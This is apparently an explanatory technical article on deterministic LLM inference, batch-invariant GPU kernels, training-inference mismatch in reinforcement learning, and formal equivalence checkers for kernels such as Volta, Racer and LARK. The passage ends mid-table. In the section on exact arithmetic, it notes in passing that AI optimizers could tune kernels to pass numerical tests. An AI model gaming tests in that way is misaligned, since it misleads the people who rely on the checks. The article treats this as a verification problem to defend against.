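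All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so answers that differ in one token can differ more as they continue.

### Thread timing and batch size

People usually blame thread timing for results that differ from run to run. When many blocks of threads add their subtotals to one memory cell, they can use atomic additions, which the hardware carries out one at a time so that none is lost. The order of the additions depends on which blocks finish first, and a different order can change the rounding, so two runs on the same input can give different totals.

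Thinking Machines Lab found that generating text typically involves no atomic additions, so they were not the cause of the differing results. A kernel can instead split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and add the five subtotals in a fixed order, with almost no loss of speed. When the lab's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, they got identical bits every time. Atomic additions are more of an issue in training, where FlashAttention's backward pass commonly uses them. A Triton version that avoids them does 40% more arithmetic.

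The answers varied because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many kernels divide their work according to the batch size, so they can group the sums for the same request differently from one run to the next.

To demonstrate this, the engineers multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the multiplication with that row as the first of 2,048. The two results for the row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because its inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so a running total can reach about a billion before the terms cancel, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 64 apart. Repeating either calculation still gives the same bits every time.

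A server like this is deterministic if all users' requests count as its input. Each user sees only their own request, so the results look random to them.

A kernel is batch-invariant if the output for a request never depends on the rest of the batch. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define this for a kernel K and a request x. If x is at position i in batch B and at position j in batch B′, then

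K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ

must hold in every bit, for every permitted x and every pair of batches that contain it.

### Fixing the order of every sum

Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only the operations that add up many numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm computes one sum per row, and the usual kernel assigns each row to one block of threads. When a batch has too few rows to keep the GPU busy, a fast kernel splits each row among several blocks, which regroups the sum. The simplest batch-invariant kernel never splits a row. This leaves part of the GPU idle on small batches, but those finish quickly anyway.

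A matrix multiplication kernel divides its output into tiles, and one block computes all the sums in a tile. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 entries has only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, too few to occupy a large GPU, so a fast kernel may split each sum between blocks. It may also switch to smaller tensor-core instructions for small batches, and these can add numbers in a different order internally. The engineers compiled one configuration and used it for every shape, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

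Attention is harder because it also sums over earlier tokens, whose intermediate results the server keeps in a cache. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in groups of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two sets separately, it needs five groups, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, instead of the four it would need if all 128 tokens had arrived together. The engineers solved this by writing the new tokens into the cache before the sum begins, so that the grouping is always the same.

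When a model generates text one token at a time, attention also has to split long sums among blocks to stay fast. Kernels usually choose the number of pieces to suit the load, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load.

With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the standard kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. A better attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds.

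### Noise that can hide a defect

If the reference's output varies from run to run, no rewrite can match it bit for bit, and the reference would fail a bitwise comparison with itself. A tester has to accept differences at least as large as that variation, so a defect with a smaller effect can pass.

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured this variation in vLLM. A small Qwen model answered 3,380 questions from five benchmarks at temperature 0, and Rane counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Rane also switched on, one at a time, seven speed features that would leave the output unchanged in exact arithmetic. Two other changes, one to the attention cache and one to the model's weights, lose precision by storing numbers in 8 bits.

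| Change | Grades that changed, standard kernels | Grades that changed, batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server | 1.38% | 0 |
| Sending the same questions in another order | 1.72% | 0 |
| Each of seven "exact" speed features | 1.47% to 1.78% | 0 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 3.36% | 3.91% |
| 8-bit weights | 3.38% | 3.43% |

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss of precision. With the standard kernels, the 8-bit cache changed accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled (63 against 61 in one comparison). Counting changed grades reveals the loss, but only if the tester knows how many grades change when the server hasn't, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. Pairs of restarts of the same server differed on anywhere from 25 to 62 questions, and Rane's acceptance rule rejected an unchanged server when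 it estimated the noise from the pair that differed least. With batch-invariant kernels, one run before the change and one after are enough.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports larger noise on a heavily loaded vLLM server. Up to 9.8% of the answers to a set of school math problems were graded differently between runs, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. With that much noise, a rule that rejects a kernel for lowering accuracy by one percentage point would be unreliable without many repeated runs.

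Restarting an engine can change its results because the engine may time several kernels at startup and keep the fastest. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports that reruns were bit-identical when they reused the earlier choice of kernels. With that choice fixed, 99.3% of token log-probabilities agreed between batch sizes of 8 and 256. In that setup, the choice of kernel affected results more than the batch size did.

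A 2025 fault at Anthropic shows how long a defect can stay in production when its symptoms are irregular. On August 25 the company deployed code meant to improve how its Claude models choose tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the code triggered a hidden bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The compiler mistranslated "approximate top-k", an operation that quickly finds the highest-scoring tokens.

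The bug appeared only in some configurations. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code from that model on September 4. The engineers later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug and withdrew the code from that model on September 12. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but withdrew the code there too as a precaution. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms were unaffected.

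Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Two other bugs were degrading Claude's answers in the same weeks, and InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as saying that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. A single odd answer is also weak evidence of a bug, because chatbots' answers normally vary. Anthropic worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler and switched to an exact top-k operation with higher precision.

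### What identical bits cost

Once the order of additions in every sum is fixed, a tester can require a rewrite to match the reference output bit for bit. This requirement rules out most rewrites that regroup a sum, as many fast rewrites do.

Some changes do meet this requirement. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared 18 configurations of one kernel in a Qwen model, and all gave the same bits as the configuration used in a deterministic mode. But two versions of an attention kernel that differed only in tile width gave different results for 31 of 32 values. The researchers could not tell the two cases apart from the source code, so they had to measure.

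Under a less restrictive rule, a rewrite may add numbers in a different order from the reference, provided the order is the same for every batch. Its output must still match the reference within a tolerance. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance makes sense and found that 19 violated it. One attention kernel used the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split its sums into. The usual correctness tests don't check for batch invariance.

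Their tool, BIEvolve, adds the rule to existing kernel-writing agents. It searches the source code for settings that depend on the batch and compares a request's output bit for bit across several batches. The share of correct kernels with no detected violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the agents kept 91.8% of their average speedup, or 86.0% on tasks where the original kernel had broken the rule. In a separate set of 200 candidates, adding the source-code search to the checks that run the kernels raised the share of known violations caught from 55% to 92%.

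Making a whole serving system deterministic can slow it down far more. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine for running language models, both have deterministic modes that build on Thinking Machines Lab's work. Xin and colleagues tested these modes with two large models on four GPUs. The time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as with standard settings in SGLang, and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers with growing queues. Rane saw a slowdown of only about 4%, with a small model on one consumer GPU that was also running other jobs.

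*LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch, including requests that don't need it, onto the slower kernels, which reduced throughput by 56% in one test.

Much of this slowdown seems avoidable. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine chooses among them according to the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values in the selection code that make this choice depend on the batch and fixes them in advance. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had to fix six values. When tuned to the expected traffic, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Settings tuned for the wrong traffic could be slow, in one case taking 4.17 times as long as the right ones.

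Results can also vary in a "deterministic mode". In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores for the next token while varying the batch, how the engine split the prompt, and its use of the cache. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons on a Llama model. On Google's Gemma3-4B, the four deterministic setups they tried in vLLM and SGLang passed between 209 and 447 of the 784.

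The Vosti inference engine comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching never change a request's scores. A separate tool uses an SMT solver to prove that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for every batch. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof assumes that the Triton compiler is correct, and it establishes only that results are repeatable, not that they are correct.

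### Training on text from a slightly different model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, an inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers and a separate training program computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

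Let π(y | x) be the training program's probability for answer y to question x, μ(y | x) the inference engine's, and R(x, y) the score. The update should follow the average of

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

over answers drawn from π. The answers actually come from μ, which biases the average. Multiplying each term by π(y | x) / μ(y | x) removes the bias, a correction called importance weighting.

The two probabilities are usually close, but in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), their logarithms differed by as much as 1.0 for a few tokens, which means one probability was about 2.7 times the other. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a tiny difference can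 change which parts a token goes through.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on math problems in three ways. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through. With importance weighting, training went smoothly, and the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. Training also went smoothly when the engineers made the sampling and training systems produce bitwise identical results, and the divergence was exactly zero.

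Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a training recipe known to collapse in BF16. With standard kernels, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's score on a math competition dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both systems produced identical bits, the reward reached 0.843, but training took 1.18 times as long per token. In another experiment with a Llama model, the standard systems agreed bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

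Importance weighting takes less compute than matching every bit, and it also prevented the collapse in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment. But *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that it leaves a "deployment gap", because training finds the best weights for the training program's arithmetic, while users get outputs computed with the inference engine's arithmetic. The paper proposes using FP16 for both training and inference. This 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits, compared with 8 in BF16, so rounding differences are smaller, though they don't disappear.

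Batch-invariant kernels don't remove the mismatch between training and inference if the two systems split the model across different numbers of GPUs, because the subtotals from each GPU are grouped differently when they are added. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) tested this with vLLM on four GPUs and a training program that did not split the model. Batch-invariant kernels narrowed the gap only slightly. Adding the subtotals in one fixed tree-shaped order, whatever the number of GPUs, made the two systems' probabilities identical for every token.

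## Volta, an equivalence checker that treats numbers as exact

Volta treats every number as an exact real number and checks whether two kernels compute the same mathematical function. Because it ignores rounding, it permits the regrouped sums that a bitwise rule excludes. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Dubey, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) introduced Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. The final version (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) appeared at OOPSLA, a programming-languages conference.

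Volta works on PTX and needs no information about how the faster kernel was produced. The user supplies the two kernels, the number of threads, and the sizes and locations of the input and output arrays.

### Running a kernel on symbols

Volta uses symbolic execution, which means it runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. If a thread loads x₁ and x₂ and adds them, its register holds the expression x₁ + x₂. At the end, each output cell holds a formula that gives its value for every possible input.

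A GPU can interleave a block's threads in a huge number of ways, but Volta runs them in only one order. It runs the first thread until that thread reaches a barrier, then the second, and so on. Once all the threads that a barrier waits for have arrived, they continue. If every unfinished thread is stuck at a barrier, the kernel has a deadlock.

Volta also records which threads have read or written each memory cell, and which threads have synchronized with them since. If thread 0 writes to a cell and thread 1 reads it with no barrier in between, Volta reports a data race, even though the write came first in the order Volta used.

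One thread order is enough because of confluence. If two threads can each take a step, and the steps don't conflict over a memory cell, the result is the same whichever goes first. Repeatedly swapping neighboring steps can turn any order into any other, so a kernel without races gives the same formulas in every order. Driscoll and colleagues proved confluence in Agda, a proof assistant, for a small language that models the relevant parts of PTX.

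Volta then subtracts one kernel's formula for each output cell from the other's and rewrites the difference in a standard form. The two outputs are equal if everything cancels.

### Softmax with a running maximum

A softmax kernel that subtracts the largest score usually computes the denominator in two passes through the scores, one to find the largest score and one to add up the exponentials. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, combined the two passes into one, which made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast because the kernel reads memory less often. FlashAttention uses the same method.

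The one-pass kernel keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running total, d. When it reads a score x, the maximum becomes m′, which is the larger of m and x. The old total was relative to m, so the kernel rescales it before adding the new term:

d′ = d × e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′).

Take three scores, and let M₂ be the larger of the first two and M₃ the largest of all. After simplifying the first step, the final total is

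d = (e^(x₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂)) × e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so M₂ cancels:

d = e^(x₁ − M₃) + e^(x₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃).

The two-pass kernel computes exactly this sum. Driscoll and colleagues compare the one-pass kernel with a simpler reference that subtracts nothing. The first output of the one-pass kernel is e^(x₁ − M₃) / d. Cancelling the factor e^(−M₃) from the top and bottom leaves

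e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃),

which is the reference's formula.

Rounding can make the one-pass and two-pass kernels give different results. Suppose a single thread reads a million scores of 0 followed by one score of 17, in 32-bit arithmetic. The exact denominator is 1 + 1,000,000 × e⁻¹⁷, or about 1.04140. The one-pass kernel adds 1 a million times without error, rescales the total once at the end, and gets 1.04140. The two-pass kernel finds the maximum of 17 in its first pass, so it adds e⁻¹⁷ a million times in its second. Most of those additions round down, and it gets about 1.04106. Its last output is therefore 0.96056, compared with 0.96025 from the one-pass kernel, a difference that exceeds KernelBench's tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

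The kernels can also give different results when scores are infinite. Attention kernels often give a score of minus infinity to words that the model should ignore. If the first score is minus infinity, the simple one-pass kernel subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity and gets NaN, which spreads to every output. The two-pass kernel works as long as at least one score is finite.

### What "sound" and "complete" cover

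Volta's soundness theorem states that if the formulas match, the two kernels give the same output for every real-valued input and every order of the threads. Its completeness theorem states that if the formulas don't match, the outputs differ for some real-valued input, so Volta never rejects a kernel that is correct in exact arithmetic.

Both theorems apply to a class of kernels that Driscoll and colleagues call structured CTAs (CTA, short for "cooperative thread array", is Nvidia's term for a block). The number of threads and the size of every array must be known in advance. The branches a thread takes and the memory addresses it uses may depend on the thread's number but not on the data. The threads may synchronize only through barriers that make them wait. Under these conditions, each thread follows a fixed list of instructions once its loops are unrolled. Volta checks these conditions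 as it runs and stops if a kernel breaks them.

Completeness also requires a method that always recognizes equal formulas. Driscoll and colleagues prove that one exists for sums of terms of the form p × e^h, where p and h are polynomials in the inputs. Once terms with the same exponent are combined, such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. The proof lets the inputs grow along a line on which one exponential outgrows the rest. Dividing the sum by that exponential makes the other terms shrink to zero, so the polynomial that multiplied it must shrink to zero too, and only the zero polynomial does that. The same argument then removes the remaining terms one by one.

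The proof does not cover maxima or exponentials inside exponentials, which arise when one softmax feeds another. Volta has simplification rules for both, but they may not always be enough. In the softmax example, the maximum cancels out whatever its value.

In practice, Volta compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way. It could therefore miss a mistake that affects only the last block, such as a missing size check at the edge of a matrix. The Agda proof covers confluence but not the other theorems or Volta's code, which is part of the trusted base.

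Volta also rejects some important kernels. It cannot check a rewrite that divides the work among a different number of blocks. It excludes top-k kernels, which mixture-of-experts models use to choose parts of the network, because their branches depend on the data. It does not support square roots of unknown numbers, which RMSNorm needs, or the asynchronous instructions in many of the fastest recent kernels.

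### Kernels by people, compilers and language models

Volta took less than three minutes for each kernel in its evaluation. The times below include symbolic execution of both kernels.

| Kernels proved equivalent to a reference | Written by | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sums of 128 numbers | people | under 0.01 s |
| 7 matrix multiplications | people | 121–135 s |
| 3 versions of FlashAttention | people | 158–163 s |
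| 1 convolution | language model | 46 s |
| 3 matrix multiplications | Claude Code | 42–53 s |
| 3 matrix multiplications | TileLang, a compiler | 4–79 s |

A language model produced the convolution kernel in 13 rounds of optimization, and the kernel ran at 1.8 times PyTorch's speed. Z3, the SMT solver that Alive2 uses, could not prove equivalence for even one output of the three FlashAttention kernels. It still failed after more than five minutes when the researchers gave it the rule for multiplying exponentials.

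The sums come from a well-known Nvidia tutorial that presents seven versions, each faster than the last. Volta rejected the last three because of data races. These versions rely on groups of 32 threads running in lockstep, which Nvidia's newer chips no longer guarantee. Volta also found five known races in two open-source projects and accepted the code after the developers fixed them.

This is good evidence that the method works on real kernels, but the sample is small. Volta's developers chose the kernels, and most are variations on a few operations.

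### Racer and production libraries

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) tested the approach on a much larger scale, with 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source collections. Its tool, Racer, also runs PTX on symbols and treats numbers as exact, but it covers every block and can follow a computation through several consecutive kernels. It supports atomic additions and some asynchronous copies as well. To save time, Racer proves equivalence for one output cell and reuses the proof for cells whose formulas differ only in input names.

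Racer proved 1,698 of the kernels (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. It could not run 499 and timed out on 14. The other 197 needed further inspection. Vu and Tan identified 82 distinct bugs, 76 of them new. They found six of the 82 by reading code and formulas by hand after Racer returned no conclusive result. Developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new bugs.

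Vu and Tan then asked which of the 82 bugs other methods would find. The "exhaustive test" below is a hypothetical test that tries every possible input with a good reference and the right launch settings, but still uses a tolerance. Compute Sanitizer is Nvidia's tool for finding memory and synchronization errors in running kernels.

| Why ordinary tests miss the bug | Bugs | Exhaustive test | Compute Sanitizer | Volta |
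|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a rare input value | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on old memory contents or untested settings | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Writes outside the output array | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

One of the six bugs with errors below the tolerance was in a normalization kernel from FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels. The kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It later computed v as 1/r² + ε instead of 1/r² − ε, so the result was always too large by 2ε, which an ordinary test accepts as rounding error.

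Volta scored low mostly because it lacks features. It stopped at an unsupported instruction in 41 of the 82 cases. The comparison also favors Racer because it includes only bugs that Vu and Tan found while using Racer. Their proofs also depend on the references, some of which a language model drafted under their direction.

### One output at a time

A tool that has to check millions of output cells may never finish. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) argues that it can find most bugs without checking them all. A bug may need a rare input to trigger it, but once triggered, it usually makes many outputs wrong. The paper's tool, Dirigo, therefore picks one output cell, works back to the inputs that affect it, and uses Z3 to check whether any values of those inputs make the two programs give different results.

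Dirigo was run on 6,988 kernels from Sakana's archive that combine several PyTorch operations and had passed the correctness test. It found bugs in 600 of them (8.6%). In 3,341 others, every cell it checked was correct. It timed out on 1,175 and did not support the remaining 1,872. Many kernels in the archive are near-copies of one another, so the 600 are not all independent mistakes.

In one of the buggy kernels, a loop stops a step early and adds up only 32 of 64 partial results. The next operation is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs. With KernelBench's random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative, so GELU returns almost zero for both. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005, which is within the tolerance of 0.01.

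Dirigo found 374 of the 600 bugs during symbolic execution, mostly races and bad memory accesses. The other 226 produced wrong values, and the first cell checked exposed 218 of them. This supports the hypothesis for bugs Dirigo can find, but Dirigo would miss most bugs that affect only a few cells. For each wrong value, Dirigo also had to produce an input on which the real programs visibly disagreed. It discarded 221 apparent mismatches for which it had no such input.

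A full proof requires checking every cell. Dirigo did this for 1,646 kernels, but the estimated time for some others was as long as seven years. By default, Dirigo treats two slightly different formulas for GELU as equal, so some of its proofs allow a small approximation as well as rounding.

### Triton code and asynchronous kernels

*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes early work on a tool that compares PyTorch and Triton programs before they are compiled to PTX. The tool turns both programs into formulas about single numbers and passes them to Z3. On KernelBench's single-operation problems, it proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. The method suits code without loops. Because the tool doesn't check the PTX, it would miss any mistake the Triton compiler makes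 later.

One of the two bugs was a constant truncated to fit in 32 bits, with an error about a hundredth of a typical tolerance. It is debatable whether this is a bug, since a 32-bit kernel has to round its constants somehow. An exact checker flags a constant that the programmer rounded but ignores the same rounding when an instruction does it.

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the asynchronous kernels that Volta leaves out. In these kernels, one group of threads requests the next block of data while another computes with the current one. The kernels' barriers count data as well as threads. If a thread registers two copies separately and the first copy arrives before the thread registers the second, the count drops to zero and the barrier opens too early, so the kernel may compute with data that hasn't arrived.

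SentryWard checks that no order of events can cause this, then compares formulas over the reals as Volta does. It verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Its findings led to fixes in vLLM and Nvidia's CUTLASS library, among others. The researchers also used it to remove barriers that a kernel did not need, which cut running time by up to 15%. SentryWard assumes that each write is visible to other threads immediately, which real GPUs do not always guarantee.

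### What exact arithmetic rules out and lets through

For the shapes and blocks it covers, an exact proof rules out most of the faults that random tests miss. A missing ReLU changes the formula even if the test inputs include no negative numbers. A skipped term or a wrong index also changes it, however small the effect on the output. The checker uses no test inputs, so an AI optimizer can't pass it by tuning a kernel to them.

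The proof does not cover precision. Volta treats a conversion from 32 to 16 bits as having no effect, so it accepts a kernel that keeps its running totals in 16 bits as equivalent to one that keeps them in 32. Shah and Shrestha's audit does check for this difference. Racer accepts atomic additions in any order because exact sums don't depend on order, even though the actual results may vary from run to run.

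An exact proof also does not cover overflow or non-finite values. A softmax kernel that subtracts the smallest score instead of the largest is equivalent to a correct one over the reals, but it overflows on scores of 0 and 100. A ReLU that turns NaN into 0 would also pass the check.

In the GPT-2 failure that Qiu and Yao traced, rounding caused two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic to give different results. FlashAttention computes δ from the attention output and its gradient, but δ also equals the sum of the attention weights, each multiplied by its gradient. In BF16, training broke down with the first formula but stayed stable with the second.

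An exact proof still makes numerical testing easier because it rules out mistakes in the formula. The remaining tests only need to measure rounding error and check for overflow, on inputs chosen for that purpose. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) instead reasons about 32-bit arithmetic directly and finds faults in AI-written kernels that proofs over the real numbers miss.

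## LARK, proofs written by AI agents and checked by Lean

Volta and Racer decide equivalence with their own code, so relying on their verdicts means trusting that code. A proof assistant with a small proof checker can decide equivalence instead if someone writes the proofs, and language models can now do much of that work. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. LARK takes a kernel in PTX, CUDA or HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) and a PyTorch module. It either proves that the two compute the same function in exact arithmetic or rejects the kernel.

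Volta compares a kernel with a second PTX kernel, which someone has to trust. LARK's reference is the PyTorch module itself, restated in Lean.

### A machine model and a translator, both fixed in advance

A proof about a kernel needs a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. LARK's developers fixed this model before any kernel arrived, so neither the kernel's author nor the proving agents can influence it. The model records each thread's registers and current instruction, along with the memory of each thread, each block and the whole GPU. Each register or memory cell is either still undefined or holds an integer, a truth value, an exact real number or minus infinity.

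Each instruction either changes this state in a defined way or causes a fault. Reading an undefined cell causes a fault, as does any operation that would give a NaN or plus infinity, such as dividing by zero. LARK issues no certificate for a kernel that could fault on a permitted input.

To check the model, the developers ran each instruction on a real GPU with random operands and compared the results with the Lean definition. This exposed at least one mistake. The model had defined a fast exponential instruction as eˣ, but the hardware computes 2ˣ.

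A translator, which is ordinary code with no language model, converts the kernel's text into data that Lean can use in proofs. If it misread the kernel, the proof would apply to a different program, so a formatter converts the data back into text, which must match the original file byte for byte. For example, if the translator read an addition as a subtraction, the formatter would print a subtraction and the comparison would fail. A translation error can go undetected only if the formatter makes a matching one. The PTX formatter has 320 lines, compared with 1,405 for the code that reads PTX, so there is less code to trust.

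The translator rejects any kernel that uses features the model doesn't cover, including atomic additions, BF16, 8-bit numbers and the asynchronous instructions found in many of the fastest recent kernels.

### Three obligations and the theorem

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proof with an AI-written matrix multiplication of about 300 lines of PTX. Each block of 32 threads computes one tile of the output AB in 16 rounds. In each round, the threads copy a strip of A and the matching strip of B to shared memory. The tensor cores then multiply the strips and add the products to running totals.

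The threads need a barrier at the end of each round. Without it, a fast thread could overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. One version of the kernel lacks this barrier. It can still pass every test, because the reads may always finish in time on a given GPU, but PTX doesn't guarantee that they will.

LARK's first obligation is to prove that the kernel has no data races. Let Wⱼ be the set of memory cells that thread j writes between two barriers, and Rⱼ the set it reads. For every two different threads j and k,

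Wⱼ ∩ Wₖ = ∅ and Wⱼ ∩ Rₖ = ∅.

A similar condition applies to whole blocks. The translator works out these sets from the kernel's addresses and generates a proof, which Lean checks. For the version without the barrier, the attempt fails and produces a counterexample in which two threads use the same cell of shared memory. A kernel that meets this obligation gives the same result in every thread order, so the rest of the proof can run the threads one at a time, much as Volta does.

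The second obligation concerns the program's structure. Compiled code is a long list of instructions and jumps that doesn't show tiles or sums explicitly, and a proof about it would have to repeat the same argument many times. An agent therefore rewrites the list as nested loops, a step the developers call segmentation. In the example, twelve instructions become a group of three that runs four times, inside a loop that runs 16 times. The agent may get this wrong, so for translation validation it must also prove in Lean, for each rewrite, that both versions reach the same final state from every permitted starting state.

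For the third obligation, agents prove that the segmented version computes what the PyTorch module does. The matrix multiplication calls for a proof by induction. After j rounds, the running total for one entry is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₆ⱼb₁₆ⱼ,

where the a's come from a row of A and the b's from a column of B. After 16 rounds, the total contains all 256 products and equals the entry of AB.

Let S(x) be the PyTorch module's output on input x, and K(σ) the state in which kernel K finishes when it starts from state σ. In(σ, x) means that σ holds x in the agreed places, with the agreed number of threads and no overlap between arrays. Out reads the result from the agreed place. The three obligations together give the theorem, for every permitted x and every σ:

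In(σ, x) ⟹ K finishes without a fault, and Out(K(σ)) = S(x).

Since σ can be any state that contains the input, a certified kernel cannot depend on what an earlier program left in memory. Racer found several bugs caused by such a dependence. Each certificate covers one set of array sizes.

The theorem still holds if the kernel also writes to memory it shouldn't, as some kernels in Racer's evaluation did, because the model's memory is unbounded and Out covers only the output array.

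Fixed definitions generate the theorem from the task's list of arrays and sizes, so no agent writes it. Lean must accept the proof without "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, and without axioms beyond its three standard ones. An agent's mistake wastes effort but doesn't lead to a false certificate.

### What the agents proved, and the cost

The main test used KernelCraft, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. The researchers generated one kernel for each task and language and gave every model the same kernels. The table shows how many of the twelve single-operator kernels each of four smaller models certified.

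| Model | PTX | CUDA | HIP | Average input tokens per certified PTX kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 315 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 715 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 446 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 148 million |

The two weakest models certified only kernels that process each number separately, such as ReLU. Both GLM models also certified softmax and the normalizations on most targets, but only GLM 5.3 certified the matrix multiplication and the ordinary convolution. On PTX, every model failed on the same two kernels, a batched matrix multiplication and a depthwise convolution. The agents couldn't carry the kernels' long chains of tensor-core steps through the proof, but nothing suggested that the kernels were wrong.

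Claude Opus 5.5 certified all five fused kernels (kernels that combine several operations), including FlashAttention. It used 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens on average. GLM 5.3 certified only one of the five.

The input token counts are so high because each turn resends the whole conversation to the model. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per certified single-operator kernel, including failed attempts. For a kernel it supports, Volta takes less than three minutes and uses no language model. At LARK's prices, someone searching through hundreds of versions of a kernel could afford to certify only the final candidates.

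LARK also rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers deliberately broke, each by changing one thing in a correct ReLU, softmax or matrix multiplication. Eleven failed fixed checks, 10 failed the race obligation, and Lean rejected the theorem's statement for 3. For the other 18, the equivalence proof failed and an AI analyst showed that the kernel computed a different function.

A system that rejected everything would also get 42 out of 42, so the result is meaningful only together with the certificates for correct kernels. The counts come from final runs, after corrections to the specifications' premises and to the way LARK reads the output. Both are part of the trusted base, so the corrections show that it can contain mistakes.

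### Ten production kernels

Zhang and colleagues also sampled ten kernels from open-source projects, including vLLM and SGLang, and certified nine. None exactly matched the code that its project ships. Most of the changes only put the code in a form the translator can read, but eight of the nine also had changes that affect what the code does. The team recorded all of these changes.

Some changes are minor, such as reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. A more important example is vLLM's AWQ kernel, which multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits. The adapted version leaves out the step that unpacks them, so the certificate covers the multiplication but not the unpacking, where a mistake would be easy to make.

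LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from the teaching project llm.c, because of a data race. In its last pass, each thread reads an output cell before writing its own. Near the end of a row, some threads read the row's last cell while another thread may be writing it. The kernel never uses the values they read, so the race is harmless and no comparison of outputs could reveal it. GLM 5.3 identified two conflicting threads and the cell after 10 turns and 9.8 million input tokens. Opus 5.5 certified a version with one line changed.

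The race obligation forbids all races because proving that a race is harmless would require a model of what happens when two threads race. Some correct kernels contain harmless races, so they will need small rewrites before LARK accepts them.

### What a LARK certificate assumes

Zhang and colleagues attach a list of assumptions to every certificate. The main ones are below.

| Trusted part | Reason to believe it |
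|---|---|
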